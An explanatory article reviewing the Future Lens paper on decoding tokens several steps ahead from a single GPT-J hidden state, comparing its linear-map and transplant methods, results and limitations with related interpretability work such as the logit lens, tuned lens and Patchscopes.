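# Future Lens: decoding later tokens from a single transformer hidden state

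## Hidden states and the question the paper asked

A large language model writes text in small pieces, or tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, adds one of them to the text and runs again. This procedure only requires the model to choose one token at a time, but the vectors inside it might also carry information about later tokens. *Future Lens* tests whether they do. Koyena Pal, Jiuding Sun, Andrew Yuan, Byron C. Wallace and David Bau published the paper in December 2023 at CoNLL, the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning. All were at Northeastern University except Yuan, who was at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

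Future Lens asks whether a model's internal representation of one token, at position t, is enough on its own to reliably anticipate the tokens at position t+2 and later. Pal and colleagues conjectured that it is, and tested this on a single open model, GPT-J-6B. They had some grounds for the conjecture. For example, Kevin Meng and colleagues had traced information from the subject of a sentence to a prediction about that subject many tokens later.

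Pal's interest in the question began with memorised text. In *Opening AI's Black Box*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Pal recalled noticing that a couple of tokens from something like a license code were often enough for a model to reproduce the next 11 or 20 exactly as they appeared in the training data. Pal then wondered whether a single vector inside the model already holds the whole of a shorter phrase such as "New York City", which people treat as one thing but the model has to produce in three steps.

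### From text to hidden states

A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and models differ in how they split text into tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

GPT-J is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and it handles a prompt in three stages. An embedding step turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors one layer at a time. Finally the decoder head takes the last vector in the row, as it stands after the last layer, and turns it into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Pal and colleagues write the whole computation as

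$$G(x) = D(b_L(\cdots(b_2(b_1(E(x))))\cdots))$$

where E is the embedding step, b₁ to b_L are the layers and D is the decoder head.

A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. Other authors call it an "activation" and call the series of hidden states at one position the "residual stream". Each layer computes an update and adds it to the state it receives, so the state at a position is a running total that grows more informative with depth. Part of the update comes from attention, which in these models lets a position draw on its own state and the states at earlier positions, but not later ones.

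When the model processes "Madison Square Garden is located in", the hidden states at "in" can contain information from "Madison", "Square" and "Garden", but not from any later words. Those words do not exist yet, and appending them does not change the states at "in". So if a state at "in" holds information about a later word, the model must have computed it from the prompt and its weights.

Pal and colleagues generated text from GPT-J with greedy decoding, which runs the model once for each new token, picks the token with the highest probability, and appends it to the prompt before the next run.

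The model is small by present standards. *GPT-J 6B*, the model's documentation (Wang and Komatsuzaki, 2021), lists about 6.05 billion parameters, 28 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. The decoder head outputs 50,400 scores, but the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, uses only 50,257 of those entries. Pal and colleagues treat each word of the Madison Square Garden prompt as one token. On that count, the prompt has six positions and the 28 layers produce 6 × 28 = 168 hidden states, and the methods in *Future Lens* start from one of them.

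### Counting the steps ahead

Pal and colleagues use that prompt to fix their numbering. They read a state at the last position, "in", and count the tokens of the continuation from zero:

| N | Text the model has when it predicts | Token it predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Madison Square Garden is located in | New |
| 1 | Madison Square Garden is located in New | York |
| 2 | Madison Square Garden is located in New York | City |

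N=0 is therefore the ordinary next token, and N=1 is the second token after the state, at position t+2 in the question above. The experiments go up to N=3. The numbering is easy to misread, partly because the paper describes N=1 inconsistently, in one passage as predicting "the next token" and in another as predicting two tokens into the future. The second description fits the table.

Success at N=0 is unsurprising. The decoder head produces "New" from only the last-layer state at "in", so that state must contain "New" in a form the decoder head can use. States from somewhat earlier layers are nearly finished versions of the same vector, so they should contain it too.

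GPT-J computes "York" in another run, from the last-layer state at the position of "New". That run has "New" and the earlier words as input, so the state at "in" need not already encode "York". Training also never directly scored the state at "in" on whether "York" could be recovered from it. That state might contain only "New", with nothing to indicate whether "York" or "Jersey" comes next. This is why Pal and colleagues call N≥1 the focus of their work.

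### Two earlier lenses

People had been turning hidden states into words for three years by then. The method that started it is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.) The trick is very simple. The decoder head normally acts on the last layer, but hidden states have the same length at every layer, so one can apply it to a state from the middle of the network and see which token comes out on top. In symbols,

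$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

where $h_\ell$ is the state after layer ℓ, LayerNorm is a rescaling step and $W_U$ is the matrix that maps a state to vocabulary scores. This amounts to pretending that all the remaining layers add nothing.

The results on GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, made intuitive sense. The first layers often gave nonsense, the next gave rough guesses of the right part of speech or register, and later layers refined those guesses. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed an early guess of "oreceptor" before the model converged on the correct "oregressive". The model often had a fairly good guess long before the last layer, but when a sentence called for repeating the word "plasma", the right answer appeared only at the very end.

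According to *interpreting GPT*, a matrix built for the last layer can work on the twentieth because each layer adds to the state instead of rewriting it, which tends to keep all the layers in roughly the same coordinates. But in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions on several other models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. The lens also systematically favoured some vocabulary items, with a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The same measure gave 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a very small and a large model from the Pythia family.

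The tuned lens is their repair. Before applying the decoder head, it passes the state through a small trained map, one for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the coordinates of layer ℓ into those of the last layer, and the vector $b_\ell$ stands in for what the skipped layers add on average. Belrose and colleagues train both so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. They chose this target instead of the text's true next word so that training would not push the lens to learn things the model had not learned. The tuned lens had lower bias than the logit lens and predicted the model's output better.

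But the tuned lens still predicts only the model's output at the same position. A perfect tuned lens applied to a state at "in" gives only "New". In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Pal called this the big disadvantage of the logit lens, which shows that the model is about to produce "New" but not what it would produce next. The post that introduced the logit lens included a related warning that the states probably contain other information this kind of readout misses. *Future Lens* tries to decode some of that information, and one of its methods is in effect a tuned lens that predicts the last-layer state at a later position.

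Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a "Jacobian lens", which measures how a small change to a hidden state would shift the model's outputs at the same position and all later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. This includes tokens the model may produce later, but because the lens averages over all those positions together, it gives a ranked list of words with no order in time, and would not by itself separate N=1 from N=2. The researchers also found the tuned lens less useful than its predecessor, the logit lens, for inspecting internal computation. When a model worked through an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to show the final output instead.

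### Reading a state and changing one

The tuned lens is a probe, a small model trained to read information out of hidden states. Researchers have used probes for years to look for grammar, word meaning and other properties. They usually freeze the language model, collect its hidden states, train a classifier to predict a property from them, and report the classifier's accuracy.

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) argues that the main difficulty is the separation between the probe and the language model. The probe is trained after the language model has finished training, so its accuracy reflects what the states contain but doesn't establish whether the language model uses that content. The experiments in the review give mixed evidence on whether it does. One group used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a model's states and found that the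 model then did better on sentences that test agreement, which suggests the probe had found something the model relies on. Another group removed grammatical properties from the states and found that removing a property a probe could read very well did not necessarily do much damage to the model's predictions.

A probe may also make part of the prediction itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang trained probes on randomly assigned labels, which a probe can only get right by memorising them, and some still did well. In the Madison Square Garden example, a probe that detects "New" in the state and has learned from its own training data that "York" often follows "New" will correctly answer "York", even if the state holds no trace of "York". The logit lens avoids this problem because it has no trained parts of its own, but the objection about use still applies to it.

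To find out what a state does, one has to change it, commonly by activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this as overwriting some of the activations in one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing the effect on the output. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model predicts "Rome" when given a prompt about where the Colosseum is. When they insert the layer-20 state at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into the same layer of the Colosseum run, the prediction changes to "Paris". The logit lens, applied to that same state, ranks "France" first and "Paris" third, so its top word differs from the patched model's prediction.

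The two kinds of evidence can support each other. Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in a hidden state that most affected the tuned lens's output, erased them one at a time from the states of a Pythia model, and measured how much the model's own output changed. Directions with a larger effect on the lens tended to have a larger effect on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89 at the layer they report in detail. This is good evidence that the lens relies on much the same features as the model does to predict the next token.

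*Future Lens* uses both probes and interventions. The probes are trained linear maps. In the interventions, Pal and colleagues transplant a hidden state from one run of GPT-J into an unrelated prompt and let the model continue. If the model then produces "New York City", the transplanted state helped cause that output, but only in the new prompt. In the original sentence, GPT-J could still attend to "Madison Square Garden" when predicting "York", so it could have produced the word from that phrase without using any information about it in the state at "in".

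## Four ways to read later tokens from one state

All four methods in *Future Lens* use a single hidden state from the last position of a prompt to estimate what GPT-J will predict N steps later. In the Madison Square Garden example, this is the state at "in" after layer ℓ, and the targets are "New", "York" and "City". Two methods pass the state through a trained linear map, and two insert it back into GPT-J while it processes a different prompt.

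Pal and colleagues write T for the position of "in", $h_T^\ell$ for the hidden state there after layer ℓ, and $y_{T+N}$ for GPT-J's next-token distribution at position T+N. For example, $y_{T+1}$ is the distribution at the position of "New", and it gives "York" the highest probability.

### Two linear maps

The simplest method, direct vocabulary prediction, is one matrix multiplication. It takes the 4,096 numbers of the state at "in" and outputs a score for each of the 50,400 entries of GPT-J's decoder head:

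$$\hat z_{T+N}=g_\theta(h_T^\ell),\qquad \hat y_{T+N}=\mathrm{softmax}(\hat z_{T+N})\approx y_{T+N}$$

Here $g_\theta$ is the trained map, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Each token's score is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers, so one map has about 206 million weights. If the method works, "York" gets the highest score from the map for N=1, and "City" gets the highest score from the map for N=2. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, David Bau described this as training your own decoder head.

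Linear model approximation, the second method, keeps GPT-J's decoder head and tries to predict the vector that this head would receive N positions later:

$$\hat h^L_{T+N}=f_\theta(h_T^\ell)\approx h^L_{T+N},\qquad \hat y_{T+N}=D(\hat h^L_{T+N})$$

L is the last layer and D is the decoder head. The target is the last-layer state at "New" for N=1 and at "York" for N=2. At N=0 the method is essentially the tuned lens. The input and output each have 4,096 numbers, so this map needs only about 17 million weights.

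Pal and colleagues trained a separate map for each combination of layer and N. With 28 layers and four values of N, that makes 112 maps of each kind. They trained the maps on 100,000 token positions from the Pile, the text collection used to train GPT-J.

If a linear map succeeds, weighted sums can extract the information from the state. Pal told The Cognitive Revolution that this would have been a nice final answer. If it fails, the information could still be there but take more computation to extract. Pal and colleagues suspected that GPT-J's other layers hold memorised calculations that help turn a state into later tokens, and neither linear map uses those layers.

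### Transplanting the state into another prompt

The fixed-prompt method uses them, and requires no training. Pal and colleagues run GPT-J on "Madison Square Garden is located in" and save the state at "in" after layer ℓ. They then run GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, overwrite the state at that prompt's last token, at the same layer ℓ, with the saved one, and let the remaining layers continue as usual:

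$$\hat y_M=G(c\ \|\ h_M^\ell:=h_T^\ell)$$

In this formula c is the unrelated prompt, M is its last position, and the expression after the double bar is the replacement. Pal and colleagues tested four prompts. Two of them, "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" and "The multi-tokens present here are", end with an opening quotation mark after the quoted words. A third, "The concepts in this hidden state listed are:", ends with an opening bracket. In these three, the state from "in" is inserted where a name or phrase would naturally follow. The fourth was an end-of-document marker followed by "This state is describing about the following concept:". None of the prompts mentions Madison Square Garden, so if "New" is the first token generated, the transplanted state must have caused it.

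These prompts worked poorly for later tokens. Pal also tried much shorter ones, some little more than a full stop and an opening bracket. In the interview, he suggested that the prompts were too general to draw out later tokens in particular. Bau compared the procedure to sticking probes into someone's brain at random and hoping they smell bananas.

But a failed transplant doesn't show that the state lacks the information, which may just be less prominent. So for the fourth method, Pal and colleagues trained the prompt itself. They replaced its words with ten vectors of 4,096 numbers each, fed in where the embeddings of ordinary tokens would go. The state from "in" then replaces the state at the tenth vector's position, again at layer ℓ. GPT-J's own weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the ten vectors, so that the run with the transplant gives nearly the same probabilities as the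 original run:

$$\operatorname{argmin}\ \mathrm{KL}(\hat y_{M+N};\,y_{T+N})$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when they are identical. In the example, training at N=1 favours vectors that make the second run give "York", "Jersey" and every other token about the same probability as GPT-J did in the original sentence.

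Each layer has its own learned prompt, trained on 10,000 of the 100,000 samples. The main experiments use prompts trained at N=1 and test them at the other distances too. Each prompt has 40,960 trained numbers, about 1/400 as many as the smaller linear map and 1/5,000 as many as the larger one. A prompt that small could hardly store which phrases follow which states across a broad sample of text, so GPT-J's frozen layers must do most of the predicting. Bau described the learned prompt as a key to an ability the transformer already had. When the team tried to translate the prompt vectors back into words, they got gibberish.

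### What each method receives at N=2

For the immediate next token, the two transplant methods receive nothing from the original sentence except the state at "in". That changes from N=1 on. To test a prediction N steps ahead, Pal and colleagues append the first N tokens of the original continuation to the second prompt:

$$\hat y_{M+N}=G([c_1,\ldots,c_M,x_{T+1},\ldots,x_{T+N}]\ \|\ h_M^\ell:=h_T^\ell)$$

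Here $c_1$ to $c_M$ are either the tokens of a fixed prompt or the ten trained vectors, and $x_{T+1}$ to $x_{T+N}$ are the supplied tokens, which GPT-J produced in the original run. Supplying them is also known as teacher forcing. At N=1 the run receives "New", and at N=2 it receives "New" and "York", even if GPT-J would have predicted other tokens in this run. The linear maps never receive the supplied tokens.

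For N=2, where the right answer is "City", the four methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it receives | What produces the prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear map to vocabulary | the state at "in" | the map for layer ℓ and N=2 |
| Linear map to a later state | the state at "in" | the map for layer ℓ and N=2, then GPT-J's decoder head |
| Fixed-prompt transplant | the state at "in", a generic prompt, "New", "York" | GPT-J |
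| Learned-prompt transplant | the state at "in", ten trained vectors, "New", "York" | GPT-J |

The linear maps must therefore predict the third token after "in" without being given the first two. The transplant runs are given "New York", and "City" is a likely continuation whatever the transplanted state contains. The accuracy figures for the two groups therefore measure different things.

Pal said on The Cognitive Revolution that if one token is wrong, the ones after it are almost sure to be wrong too, so the team supplied the correct earlier tokens and tested each step separately. Pal mentioned one extra token at a time, but the published formula includes all N.

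The formula also shows how the state can influence a later token. At N=2 the prediction comes from the position of "York", two places after the transplant, so the transplanted state can affect it only through attention. If the transplant is at layer 14, the 14 layers above it can attend to the new state, but layers 1 to 14 have already used the generic prompt's own states at the transplant position. A transplant at layer 27 leaves one layer that can attend to the new state. A transplant at layer 28 leaves none, so the state can affect only the immediate next token, through the decoder head. Any score from a layer-28 transplant at N=1 or beyond, with the correct tokens supplied, therefore comes entirely from those tokens and the prompt.

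### The Future Lens grid

The paper takes its name from a visualisation tool that Pal and colleagues built with the learned-prompt method. Like the logit lens, it fills a grid with one cell for every layer and every token of a prompt. Each cell shows four predicted tokens, and a darker cell means higher average confidence in them. The published example is "Marty McFly from". Marty McFly is the hero of the film *Back to the Future*, and GPT-J splits the prompt into five tokens ("Mart", "y", "Mc", "Fly" and "from"), which makes 140 cells. These are some of the cells at "from":

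| Layer | Four tokens decoded at "from" |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | Oklahoma first time I |
| 9 | Australia movie "The |
| 13 | Boston movie "Back |
| 17 | movie Back to the |
| 24 | 1989 to the Future |
| 25 | Back to the Future |
| 26 | Back movie "Back |
| 27 | the movie "Back |
| 28 | Back future. (and a line break) |

Many of the early cells begin with a place, which is a sensible guess after "from". Words such as "book" and "movie" appear from about layer 6, and the full title appears with high confidence at layer 25. Pal and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-J has connected Marty McFly with the film by then. They also point to the cells at "y", where the surname "McDonough" or part of it appears at several layers, though the model has processed only "Marty".

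The full title appears in only one of the 28 cells at "from", though, and the layers on either side of it give fragments. Pal told The Cognitive Revolution that the tool uses the best-performing learned prompt for every layer, although the experiments trained one for each. This may partly explain the fragments, since the prompt used at most layers was trained for a different one. The fragment at layer 28 is consistent with the mechanics above, because a state transplanted there can supply "Back" but can't directly affect the tokens after it.

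Pal and colleagues also don't specify in the paper how the tool gets from the first token in a cell to the other three. It could generate freely, adding each of its own predictions to the input, or use supplied tokens as the experiments do. On the project's web page, *Anticipating Subsequent Tokens from a Single Hidden State*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) write that the decoding relies only on the information within the one hidden state, which suggests free generation.

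The cells give mixed evidence on whether the tool generates freely or receives supplied tokens. At layer 9, a run that had received "Back to the" would be unlikely to continue with "The", so free generation looks more likely there. But at layer 24, "to the Future" makes more sense after a supplied "Back" than after the tool's own "1989". At "y", layer 16 gives "Walsh" followed by "Donough", as if "Mc" had come between them. In both of these cells, the missing text could instead have come from the hidden state. The question matters for the main example. If the tokens were supplied, the cell at layer 25 would be much less impressive, because a language model needs little help to produce "Future" after "Back to the".

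### Patchscopes and the computation after a transplant

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu et al., 2024) turned this kind of transplant into a general method. The method takes a hidden state from a source prompt, optionally transforms it, and inserts it into a run on a target prompt designed to bring out particular information. The user chooses the target prompt, the model that runs it, the position and layer at which to insert the state, and the transformation. *Patchscopes* describes Future Lens as the setting in which both runs use the same model and layer, and the target prompt is a generic phrase or a set of trained vectors. The logit lens and tuned lens also fit the scheme. They insert the state at the last layer, where the target prompt makes no difference.

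Other prompts can do much more than the four generic ones. One consists of random tokens, each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself, which encourages the model to repeat whatever state comes last. On GPT-J and three other models, this prompt recovered the immediate next token better than the logit lens or the tuned lens from layer 10 upward, without any training. The poor results of Pal and colleagues' fixed prompts may therefore be partly due to the choice of prompts, as Bau acknowledged in the interview. But the repetition test covers only the immediate next token (N=0), so it doesn't show that any hand-written prompt can recover "York".

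Ghandeharioun and colleagues also found a problem they call placeholder contamination. They transplanted states into a prompt that ended in "x" and asked the model, Vicuna 13B, for a description. With a state for "Paris Hilton" from layer 6, the model described the socialite. With states from layer 7 on, it tended to describe "x" as a placeholder or a variable. Tokens generated after the transplant can still attend to the early-layer states of the "x", which the transplant leaves in place. Later tokens in Future Lens can attend to the prompt's early-layer states in the same way, so a late transplant could fail at N≥1 partly because of interference from the prompt, even if the transplanted state holds the information.

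The main caveat about successful transplants is that the layers that run afterward can add information, so a correct output doesn't guarantee that the state stored all of it. It does show that the model can get from this state to that output without further access to the source prompt. Pal and colleagues make the stronger claim that a match between the two runs reveals what the state specifically encodes.

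Bau's interpretation of the *Back to the Future* example is close to the caveat. In the interview, Bau guessed that the state contains something like a pointer, a compact vector that the model has to look up in its weights, rather than the title word by word. If so, the state identifies the film and the later layers supply its name. Likewise, the state at "in" might only indicate the city where Madison Square Garden stands, and the model might add "York" afterwards. Whether such a state "contains" the later tokens depends on whether one counts information that only GPT-J can unpack.

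*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says it is still debated how much these methods reveal beyond the input text. Some of the best evidence comes from *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, including Byron Wallace, who also co-wrote *Future Lens*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency. Patchscopes transplants averaged 38% accuracy, while the model averaged 64% when given the original text and the question without any hidden state. A correct answer on this test is therefore weak evidence that the state held the fact, since the decoding model could have worked it out from the country's name.

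To find out where the answers came from, Li and colleagues invented people and their attributes, then trained a copy of Llama on the biographies. When they transplanted this copy's states into a model without that training, they recovered none of the facts. They then did the reverse, decoding states from a model that had never learned about these people with one that had. A faithful readout should have scored zero, but the transplants scored between 24% and 50%, depending on the attribute. Lucky guesses probably account for some of this, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers and a transplant got credit if any of its many outputs contained the right one. But a second decoding method, which allowed only one attempt per question, still scored between 12% and 45%.

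Future Lens uses GPT-J as both the source model and the decoding model, so the decoding model can't add facts that the source model lacks. It can still add facts that are in GPT-J's weights but not in the transplanted state. Pal and colleagues compare the outputs of the two runs, which can't show whether a fact came from the state or from the weights.

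## What the experiments found, and how far ahead the signal reaches

Pal and colleagues tested the four methods on 1,000 token positions from the Pile, separate from the training data. On average, 535 tokens of text preceded each position. To simplify the analysis, they kept only positions where GPT-J's top prediction for the next token matched the actual text. Most of the target tokens are more ordinary than "York". At N=1, 64% are shorter than four characters and 17% are punctuation.

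The main measure is Precision@1, the share of test cases in which a method's top token is also the token GPT-J ranks first at that step of the original run. It measures agreement with GPT-J and not with the text, so a method gets credit for reproducing GPT-J's mistakes. Pal and colleagues also report surprisal, which shows how implausible the wrong answers are:

$$\text{surprisal}=-\log y_{T+N}(\hat x)$$

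Here $\hat x$ is the method's top token and $y_{T+N}$ is GPT-J's own distribution. Surprisal is low if GPT-J considers the token likely.

These are the Precision@1 scores at each method's best layer, in percent:

| Method | N=0 | N=1 | N=2 | N=3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned-prompt transplant | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Fixed-prompt transplant | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Linear map to a later state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
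| Linear map to vocabulary | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |

(The published table lacks a heading for N=0, so its first column is easy to mistake for N=1.)

All four methods do well at N=0, as expected. The abstract's figure of "more than 48%" is the learned prompt's score at N=1. With 1,000 test cases, a score like this has a margin of error of about three points, so the learned prompt's results at N=1, 2 and 3 are not very different.

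For comparison, Pal and colleagues built a bigram model, which predicts a token from a single earlier token, by counting which tokens follow which in 900,000 Pile documents. Its guess after "New" is the same whatever the rest of the sentence is about. It scored 20.1% at N=1. The learned prompt more than doubled that score, and the linear maps beat it by 7 and 9 points. The fixed prompt only matched it, even though that method used all of GPT-J, the transplanted state and the supplied token. Pal and colleagues don't specify whether the bigram model started from the supplied token ("New") or from the last token of the prompt ("in"). Only the first would be a fair comparison for the transplants.

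The learned prompt also had the best surprisal at N=1, but the fixed prompt moved from last place to second. The best values were 4.5 for the learned prompt, 8.8 for the fixed prompt, and 14.1 and 15.3 for the linear maps. When the linear maps were wrong, they tended to pick tokens to which GPT-J assigned extremely low probability. The transplant methods probably have an advantage on this measure because GPT-J produces their answers after processing the supplied tokens, and even its wrong answers tend to fit what came just before.

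### Layers, confidence and types of token

At N=0, accuracy peaks at the last layer. At N=1 and beyond, the learned prompt does best with states from the middle layers, and its N=1 accuracy peaks at layer 14 of 28. Pal and colleagues conclude that these layers encode the information about later tokens.

The transplant could also produce this pattern. Few layers can attend to a state inserted late, so the score would fall toward the end of the network even if the information were still there. The linear maps don't have this problem, and they seem to peak elsewhere. The paper's breakdown by token length implies that both maps averaged about 25% at layer 14, compared with 27.5% and 29.2% at their best layers. So the peak at layer 14 may be due as much to the learned-prompt method as to where GPT-J keeps the information.

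Accuracy rose sharply with the model's confidence in its prediction. At N=1, the learned prompt was right in 26% of cases where confidence was below 30%, 57% where it was between 30% and 60%, 77% between 60% and 90%, and 95% above 90%. Pal and colleagues suggest that people using the method can generally trust its output when the model is confident. That seems reasonable in practice, but the model is often confident because the last word or two already determine what comes next. In those cases, the supplied tokens might be enough without the hidden state.

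The method did no better on names of several tokens, such as "New York City", than it did overall, although phrases like these first made Pal curious. It scored 44%, 42% and 37% on them for N=1, 2 and 3. Pal and colleagues call these scores similar to or slightly lower than the overall results, and conclude that information about later tokens is present broadly. At N=3, however, the gap is ten points, though they don't report how many names the test set contained.

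Future Lens also sorts the N=1 results by the type of token whose hidden state was used. The learned prompt had its largest lead after lowercase tokens that begin with a space, which are mostly whole words or the beginnings of words. It scored 51.9% on these, against 26.4% and 20.8% for the linear maps. After lowercase tokens without a space, which usually continue a word, it scored only 32.5%, and the better linear map scored 25.2%.

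In the paper's table, the learned prompt beat the linear model after every type of token except uppercase tokens without a space, where it scored 23.3% and the linear map to vocabulary scored 29.2%. Only about 24 of the 1,000 test cases involved such tokens, so the difference amounts to one or two predictions and is weak evidence about the method. Still, the paper's text is wrong to claim that the learned prompt did better for every type.

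### How much of the score comes from the hidden state?

As N increases from 1 to 3, the better linear map's score falls from 29% to 16%, while the fixed prompt's score rises from 21% to 37%. The rise is odd if these scores measure how much information one hidden state contains about later tokens, since more distant tokens should be harder to recover.

The supplied tokens may explain this, though that is an inference from the paper's equations and Pal and colleagues don't discuss it. With each step ahead, a transplant run receives one more supplied token, which makes it easier for GPT-J to continue the text without help from the transplanted state. The linear maps receive none, so their scores fall with distance.

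The learned prompt's 19-point lead over the linear maps at N=1 therefore combines any advantage GPT-J's layers may have in extracting information from the state with the advantage of having the previous token, "New". The state reveals the next token 97% of the time at the end of the network, but the 48.4% comes from layer 14, where the next token is harder to decode, so having "New" can still help.

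The obvious control is to run the same learned prompt with the same supplied tokens, but with no transplanted state or with one from an unrelated passage. Any drop in accuracy would show what the original state contributed. Pal and colleagues report no such run. Comparing the learned prompt with the fixed prompt is not a substitute, because both receive the transplanted state. The learned prompt could do better by drawing more information out of the state, or simply by making GPT-J continue ordinary Pile text, which the fixed prompt, "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", does not encourage.

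The closest thing to this control is the learned prompt's score at layer 28, where the transplanted state can't affect anything after the immediate next token. At N=1, the prompt scores lower at layer 28 than at layer 14, which suggests that the state contributes something. The size of the drop matters, but the paper only plots this result and doesn't give a number.

An experiment in the appendix may be another sign of the same problem. Prompts trained at N=1 worked surprisingly well at the other distances, but prompts trained at other distances did poorly at N=1. For N=2 and N=3, this would be expected if the extra supplied tokens make the training task easier, because the prompt would then learn to rely less on the hidden state and would work poorly with only one supplied token.

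Future Lens includes a bigram baseline at N=1 but no simple baselines at N=2 and N=3. A fair comparison at N=3 would be a small model that conditions on the same three supplied tokens. Without one, it's hard to say whether 46.9% is impressive.

The test cases were positions where GPT-J predicts the next token correctly, which probably raises all the scores. Such positions are likely to include a lot of boilerplate, set phrases and the ends of long words, and the tokens after that are probably easier to predict too. The learned prompt scored only 26% when the model was unsure, so a sample of all positions would probably give a figure below 48%. This matters less for the comparison between methods, because they were all tested on the same cases.

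The paper's best evidence may be its less impressive linear result. A linear map that received only the hidden state predicted the token after next 29.2% of the time, well above the bigram model's 20.1%. This result doesn't show that GPT-J had computed "York" in advance. The map could combine "New" with traces of the preceding words, and a baseline that used several earlier tokens would be harder to beat than the bigram model, which uses only one.

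Pal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only GPT-J, mostly on English text, and no further than N=3. They suggest testing other models and finding out how many tokens ahead a single state can predict.

### How far the signal reaches in newer models

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked further ahead in three much larger models: Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B. As a control for an experiment on rhyming, they let each model continue 1,200 passages from the Pile and trained linear probes on the hidden states to predict the token k places later. Their k=1 is the ordinary next token, so k=8 corresponds to N=7. A prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five.

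Accuracy fell steadily with distance. By eight tokens ahead, probes at every layer of all three models did no better than a unigram baseline, which always guesses the most common tokens. The test set had about 21,000 positions, so sampling error is negligible.

These probes received no supplied tokens, which makes them comparable to the linear maps in *Future Lens*, and the results are similar. On ordinary text, a linear probe seems able to recover exact wording only a few words ahead. The states might still contain information about the eighth token that more data or a nonlinear probe would reveal. A probe for Qwen3-32B has almost 800 million weights, and Ma and Rui trained it on only 1,000 passages.

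Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found a similar decline in chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. They trained small nonlinear probes to predict each of the next eight tokens, both for Qwen3-32B and for a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the study's twelve tasks. On the smaller model, the probe's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time for the next two tokens (N=0 and N=1). Later tokens stayed predictable only on tasks such as counting digits, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. Accuracy on Qwen3-32B was much lower.

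Exact tokens are hard to predict, though, because a model can usually express the same content in many ways. A state might reveal roughly where a text is going without revealing the words. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried to predict the model's final answer from states during its reasoning. One task asked whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probe's accuracy stayed at chance until the model had counted the last digit, then jumped to 97% on the 7-billion-parameter model. On commonsense questions, the probe could partly predict the answer from the first few states, but it was less accurate than the model itself was when answering without reasoning.

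A shortcut can also make a broad property easier to predict. On the digit-counting task, early states predicted the length of the reasoning well, but the length of the input was enough to predict this, since longer sequences take longer to count. Where no such shortcut existed, the predictions were mostly unreliable.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, addressed this problem more directly. They had four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each, and used another language model to mark the main events, 23,355 in all. Each event was labelled by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the outside world, and could have more than one label. They then tested whether a linear probe at the end of each event could predict the labels of later events.

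In all four models, the probes predicted at least the next four events better than guesses based on how common each label was. The fourth event is typically more than a thousand characters away, far beyond the range at which anyone has recovered exact tokens from ordinary text. But readers can guess some later events from the beginning of a story. A story about a family feud, for example, will probably contain more quarrels. Jung and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on text embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes from the story so far. The hidden states did significantly better than the embeddings only for the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. A better text-based predictor might narrow that gap.

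They also tested whether the direction found by one of these probes could influence a story. In OLMo-3.1-32B, adding the direction for events between characters throughout generation raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24 points. The same approach failed in Gemma-4-31B, even though the probe had predicted the next event about as well. Neither result shows whether the model relies on this direction when nobody interferes.

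How much a state reveals also depends on how the model was trained. Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several tokens ahead as well as the next one. In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 1.5 billion parameters with and without it, and probed their last layer for tokens up to 20 places ahead. Multi-token training generally made later tokens easier to decode, but often made next-token prediction worse. One variant helped most at two to five tokens ahead, but did worse than ordinary training from 12 tokens on. Ordinary training thus seems to leave less information about the next few tokens in these states than they could hold.

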